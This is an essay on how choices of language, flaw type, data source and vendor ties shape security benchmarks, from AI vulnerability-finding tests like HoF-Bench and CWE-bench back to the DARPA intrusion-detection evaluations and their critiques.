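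Later work tends to reuse the definition. Ristea and colleagues examined 87 highly cited papers on vulnerability detection. In 86% of them the answer was yes or no, and in 63% both the input and the answer concerned a single function. They argue that function-level datasets encourage function-level detectors, which create demand for more function-level datasets. Because they chose papers for their influence and stopped collecting in September 2024, the figures describe influential work better than recent work on agents.

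### Which languages and weaknesses to include

Of the 93 datasets that Nong and colleagues classified, 45 cover a single programming language, most often C or C++. In Ristea's survey, 87% of the single-language papers covered C or C++.

This choice can change a score more than the choice of model. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 real CVEs. Each model had four attempts to find each flaw:

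| Language | CVEs | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

A builder with only the JavaScript cases could conclude that cheap models find nearly every flaw, while one with only the C cases could conclude that they miss most. Differences in the types of flaw between languages explain only part of this gap. Among the 37 authentication and authorization flaws, an average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript flaw, compared with 5.8 for PHP and 3.0 for C.

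The cause may not be the language itself. The 95 CVEs come from just eight projects, and only WeKan is mainly a JavaScript project. Flaws in larger files were also harder to find. Testing many projects in each language would separate these explanations better.

The leading model can also change with the programming language and the class of weakness. On CWE-bench, where agents must find and repair flaws, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 did best in C and C++, JavaScript and TypeScript, and Java. Muse Wonder led in Go and tied with GPT-6 Astra in Python. Across ten classes of weakness, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each led three outright, Gemini 4 Argon led two, Muse Wonder led one, and the remaining class was a tie.

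Chance probably accounts for some of these changes. The four agents were within three points of one another overall, and each class has only 17 to 40 tasks. In a class of 18, one task is worth 5.6 points. The results are better evidence that the overall ranking is fragile than that any agent specialises in a particular weakness.

Even a claim of broad coverage depends on the list the builders use. CWE-bench covers all ten categories of the OWASP Top 10, but 71 of its 185 weakness types, including writing past the end of a buffer and using memory after the program has released it, belong to none of them. A dataset could therefore cover the whole OWASP list without containing either of these common memory errors. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues drew up their own ten classes for this reason. Coverage across these classes is still uneven, ranging from 50% of the known weakness types in injection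 to 16% in access control.

### Attack or defence, and how much the model is told

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that security benchmarks favour attack tasks partly because attacks are easier to score. A captured flag or a working exploit shows that an attack succeeded, but blocking one exploit does not prove that a program is safe. An attacker also needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all.

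A high score on attack tasks is therefore weak evidence of repair ability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got a perfect score on ExploitBench but passed 64.2% of its attempts on CWE-bench, although the two tests also differ in difficulty.

Builders also decide how much help to give the model. Vul4Py, a set of Python repair tasks, supplies the CVE and hints about the file and line. HoF-Bench withholds the CVE and its description but names between one and seven files to examine, always including the main vulnerable one. These files have a median of 911 lines in total, a tiny fraction of the code in a typical CyberGym task. Simecek and colleagues say this substantially helps the scanner locate the flaw. Their results measure how often a model recognises a flaw in a file it has been told to inspect, whereas a real audit would also involve choosing the file.

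ZeroDayBench gives agents five levels of information rather than assuming a single one. Comparing scores across the levels can show how much each hint helps, although with only 22 tasks the comparison will be rough.

### Flaws that one company's system found

HoF-Bench is named after the Hall of Fame of AISLE, a company that develops commercial AI systems for finding vulnerabilities. By July 2026, this public page listed 287 CVEs that AISLE credits to its own systems, in 78 projects. Simecek and colleagues selected projects that had at least five of these CVEs and a version of the code containing them together, which left 95 CVEs in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl.

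Every dataset's filters exclude some flaws. Here the filter was a particular kind of detector, AISLE's AI system, so the test could include only flaws that the system had already found.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an AI analyser finds 40 of them, and those 40 become the test set. Two other tools each find 50 of the 100. One works much like the analyser and finds 30 of the 40 test flaws. The other, a fuzzer, finds mostly different flaws and only 10 of the 40. The first tool scores 75% and the fuzzer 25%, although both found the same number of flaws in the program.

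Such a comparison is even less fair to older tools because these projects had already been through years of human review, fuzzing and static analysis. Developers would have fixed many of the flaws those methods could find, so the flaws left for AISLE were largely ones the methods had missed.

Simecek and colleagues test whether an AI analyser can find flaws that another has already found, a narrower question that suits the data better. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in four attempts. On average, a single attempt found about 68% of the flaws that a model found in four. The model would not necessarily find 68% of all the flaws in OpenSSL or curl, because nobody knows how many flaws both it and AISLE's system would miss.

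The test also has no safe cases. Models averaged 3.4 to 4.1 separate reports for each CVE they rediscovered, and nobody checked whether the other reports were false alarms or real flaws without a CVE.

### Builders who also sell security tools

HoF-Bench comes from researchers who all worked for AISLE or had ties to it, and the scanner they used to run the models follows one of the company's designs. HoF-Bench concludes that finding vulnerabilities depends on the whole system and not on a single call to a model, which favors AISLE because it sells such systems.

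This is a reason to examine their choices, but not evidence that the results are wrong. Some findings would make an elaborate system harder to sell. Giving the models a generated security briefing raised the share of flaws found by only 2.2 percentage points, which may be due to chance, and extra rounds of review made little difference. AISLE's commercial analyser was also not among the systems tested.

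Simecek and colleagues tell readers to treat HoF-Bench as a vendor's benchmark, and they released the data and raw results. Outsiders can therefore check a weakness unrelated to AISLE's interests. GPT-5.6 terra, an OpenAI model, judged whether each report matched the CVE, and several of the tested models, including the winner, also came from OpenAI. The judge was not shown which model had written each report, but it could still have favoured writing similar to its own, and no person audited its verdicts.

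The conflict of interest is more direct when builders rank their own product. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* does this with a specialised model. A good score may still be genuine. An independent team could check by collecting other cases under its own rules and seeing whether the product still leads.

### The DARPA intrusion-detection datasets

A much older example shows how long builders' assumptions can last. An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic or a computer's logs and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. In 1998 and 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested such systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection evaluation* describes these as the first formal, repeatable and statistically significant tests of their kind.

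Lippmann, Haines and colleagues explain in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that they simulated traffic so they could launch attacks without disrupting a working Air Force base, and share the recordings without exposing secrets or private messages. They invented a base called Eyrie, where software imitated hundreds of secretaries, managers and programmers who sent email, browsed websites and logged in to other machines. A few real computers simulated thousands, and the team attacked a handful of victim machines.

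The 1998 data had seven weeks of recordings for training and two for testing, with more than 300 attacks of 38 types. Six research groups took part. The best systems detected about 80% of some familiar kinds of attack but fewer than 25% of the new attacks in the same categories. In 1999, eight groups tested their systems on data with more than 200 attacks of 58 types, including attacks from inside the base and others designed to avoid detection.

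The recordings soon spread beyond the original tests. More than 90 sites downloaded some or all of the 1998 data, and a data-mining contest used a processed version of it.

### McHugh's critique

John McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) critiques the evaluations in detail, mainly the one from 1998. McHugh worked almost entirely from the published record because he believed other researchers should be able to understand and repeat an experiment from that record alone.

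McHugh's most serious objection concerned the harmless traffic. The builders said it resembled traffic at Air Force bases, but they published no evidence that it would cause false alarms at the same rate. Real networks carry many malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and some of this debris looks just like an attack. He found no sign that the builders had included any. False alarm rates made up half of the evaluation's results, so he thought those results deserved little weight until somebody validated the traffic.

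The builders also chose the mix of attacks. The 1998 data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine, 34 break-ins from outside, 99 attempts to disable a service and 64 probes, in which an attacker scans for weaknesses. On real networks, probes were by far the most common. A system that detects 90% of probes and 20% of other attacks would detect 34% of the attacks in this mix, but 83% if nine attacks in ten were probes.

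The builders grouped attacks by what the attacker wanted. McHugh pointed out that a detector has access only to the traffic, not to the attacker's intentions. Attacks that disable a service can look completely different from one another on the network, so a score for the whole group is little help in working out what a detector can recognise.

Even the definition of an attack was unclear. Computers often probe each other for legitimate reasons, and whether a probe breaks the rules depends on the site's security policy. Eyrie had no stated policy in 1998. The builders wrote one for 1999, but McHugh thought it so permissive that it might have allowed some of the actions they counted as intrusions.

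Lincoln's team had a background in speech recognition and took one measure from that field, false alarms per day, which was often used to chart the performance of software that picks out spoken words. McHugh traced the practice to a military customer who believed that a listener could cope with only a limited number of alarms. On a computer network, however, the number per day depends on the amount of traffic. Eyrie's traffic averaged a few tens of kilobits per second, while the engineering school at Portland State University had about 10 megabits per second. McHugh estimated that at megabit rates the same detectors might produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day.

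Lippmann and colleagues answer part of this criticism. They acknowledge that the traffic was light for a large site, but say it matched what they had measured at a small Air Force base. They also describe the 1998 test as exploratory and limited. For the 1999 test, they adopted several suggestions, including attack-free training data and an analysis of why each system failed.

McHugh did not claim to have shown that the results were wrong. When he asked whether the artificial setting mattered, he answered "Perhaps and perhaps not", and he argued that the builders had the burden of showing that it did not. He also suggested that grouping the attacks differently would have helped, but called this "pure speculation".

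### A detector that should have failed

Three years later, *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) supplied the evidence that McHugh lacked. Mahoney and Chan built a detector too simple to work on a real network. It checks one byte in each incoming connection request and raises an alarm if that byte has a value that never appeared in the training data.

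They tested it on 177 attacks from the 1999 data, then mixed in real traffic from a university server and repeated the test. These are four of the versions they tried:

| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks detected | False alarms | With real traffic: attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third byte of the sender's address | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on how far a packet may travel | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
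| First byte of the amount of data the sender can accept | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| First byte of the destination port | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,664 |

The best version detected 45% of the attacks. The top four systems in the official evaluation had detected between 40% and 55%.

The detector worked because the simulated traffic varied too little. Two weeks of attack-free training data contained connection requests from only 29 outside addresses, so almost any attack from a new address stood out. The university's traffic had about four times as many requests, but they came from 24,924 addresses. Many attack packets also had a time-to-live value, which limits how far a packet can travel, exactly one lower than that of normal traffic, probably because the builders had generated the two kinds of traffic on different machines.

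The real traffic came from one server, at a later date and behind a firewall, so another site might have given different numbers. But a network with 29 outside visitors is so unlike a public server that this hardly affects the conclusion. The systems in the official evaluation could have scored well by relying on such clues, though the result does not show that they did.

*Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) describes the data as still widely used despite its known defects. Researchers kept using it partly because they lacked alternatives. The public collections of real traffic that Mahoney and Chan knew of omitted message contents to protect users' privacy. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* (Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, 2001) presents the builders' later work, a test bed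 called LARIAT that was meant to make such tests easier to develop and run.

Newer datasets have these difficulties too. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven highly cited intrusion datasets by hand and found recurring design problems. They note that builders make subtle decisions, sometimes without realising it, and that others rarely audit those decisions because network data is hard to inspect.

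### Moving to realistic data

The same thing happens outside intrusion detection. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) identifies ten pitfalls that can make a system look better than it is, and finds them common in security research, from malware detection to vulnerability discovery. Risse and colleagues credit the paper with early evidence that models can predict the right label from incidental features of code.

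Nong and colleagues report that vulnerability detectors lost more than half of their accuracy when researchers applied them to real-world code. This is strong evidence that the original scores did not reflect how the detectors perform in real use. Part of the lost accuracy had come from repetition, since up to 68% of the training and test items in some of the original datasets were near-duplicates.

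A single score can also hide large differences within a dataset. Nong and colleagues cite a study in which older detectors caught between 0% and 100% of flaws, depending on the type of weakness. A detector's average in that study would have depended mostly on how many examples of each type the builders included.

Such choices make it hard to tell whether a field is improving. Ristea and colleagues plotted the F1 scores that papers had reported on the three most popular vulnerability datasets and found no clear upward trend on any of them. This does not prove that detectors failed to improve, because each team prepared the data differently.

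### Every test has to choose

Builders can fairly reply that no test includes everything. Lincoln Laboratory could not publish an air base's private email, and CWE-bench leaves out untidy code because no exploit could show whether a repair had worked. A narrow test may also be what someone needs. A team that maintains a C library, for example, does not need a benchmark that includes PHP. McHugh himself accepted that experimenters often use artificial settings to control what they are measuring.

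This reply defends the choice but not a broader conclusion. HoF-Bench supports the claim that inexpensive models can find many of the flaws that AISLE's system found if somebody tells them which files to read, but not a claim about vulnerabilities in general. A reader who sees only "68%" in a comparison table cannot tell which claim the number supports.

### Published remedies

One remedy is to state the threat model, as CWE-bench does. The security policy that Lincoln Laboratory added in 1999 served a similar purpose. A written rule lets others dispute a label, as McHugh did when he argued that Eyrie's policy might permit some of the supposed intrusions. Writing down the rule does not broaden the selection of cases, however.

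Documentation covers more of the builders' choices. Bean and colleagues offer an eight-part checklist for builders, which includes defining the ability being tested, stating what they left out, explaining how they sampled the test items and studying the models' errors. They suggest publishing the completed checklist with a reason for every checklist item skipped. Their review does not test whether benchmarks that follow this advice predict real performance any better.

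The DARPA case suggests that documentation is necessary but not enough, because warnings have little effect when researchers have no other data to use. McHugh thought that fuller technical reports might have made his article unnecessary. But the builders had stated several of the limits, McHugh had published others, and the data still remained popular for years.

Outside reviewers can find faults that the builders missed, especially when they have the data. McHugh could only say that the traffic might be unrealistic, whereas Mahoney and Chan showed that it was. They ran a method that ought to fail, which takes little effort, and Risse's word-count classifier tested vulnerability datasets the same way. Such a test can reveal a shortcut but cannot show that none exists. Reviews also tend to come late. McHugh's appeared after both evaluations had finished, and private datasets may never be reviewed.

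Using several datasets offers a check on assumptions that nobody has noticed. *Quantifying construct validity* describes two conditions. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, which is called convergent validity, and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. A simple way to express this is to write model *i*'s score on dataset *j* as

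*s*ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *a* reflects how easy the dataset is, *b* is how strongly the dataset's scores depend on that ability, and *e* is everything else, including effects of the builders' choices that help some models more than others. If those effects differ from one dataset to the next, agreement between datasets is evidence of a shared ability.

Berriche and colleagues found that CTI-Bench and AthenaBench rank models quite differently, even on tasks with the same purpose. Speech researchers had the same problem decades earlier. Stephen Moshier, who worked on software for picking out spoken words, told McHugh that switching to another test collection changed the results, which stabilized only after his team made the collection much larger.

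The datasets also have to be independent. PrimeVul and SVEN both draw on BigVul and CrossVul, and CyberGym takes most of its cases from ARVO. Datasets with a common source can share assumptions, and a model that benefits from those assumptions will do well on all the datasets that share them. In the equation, their *e* terms would be correlated and look like ability. Flaws found in different ways, such as AISLE's CVEs, crashes from OSS-Fuzz and paid bounty reports, would give more independent evidence about a vulnerability scanner. A scanner that leads on all three probably has a broad advantage. If it leads only on AISLE's CVEs, it may just resemble AISLE's analyser.
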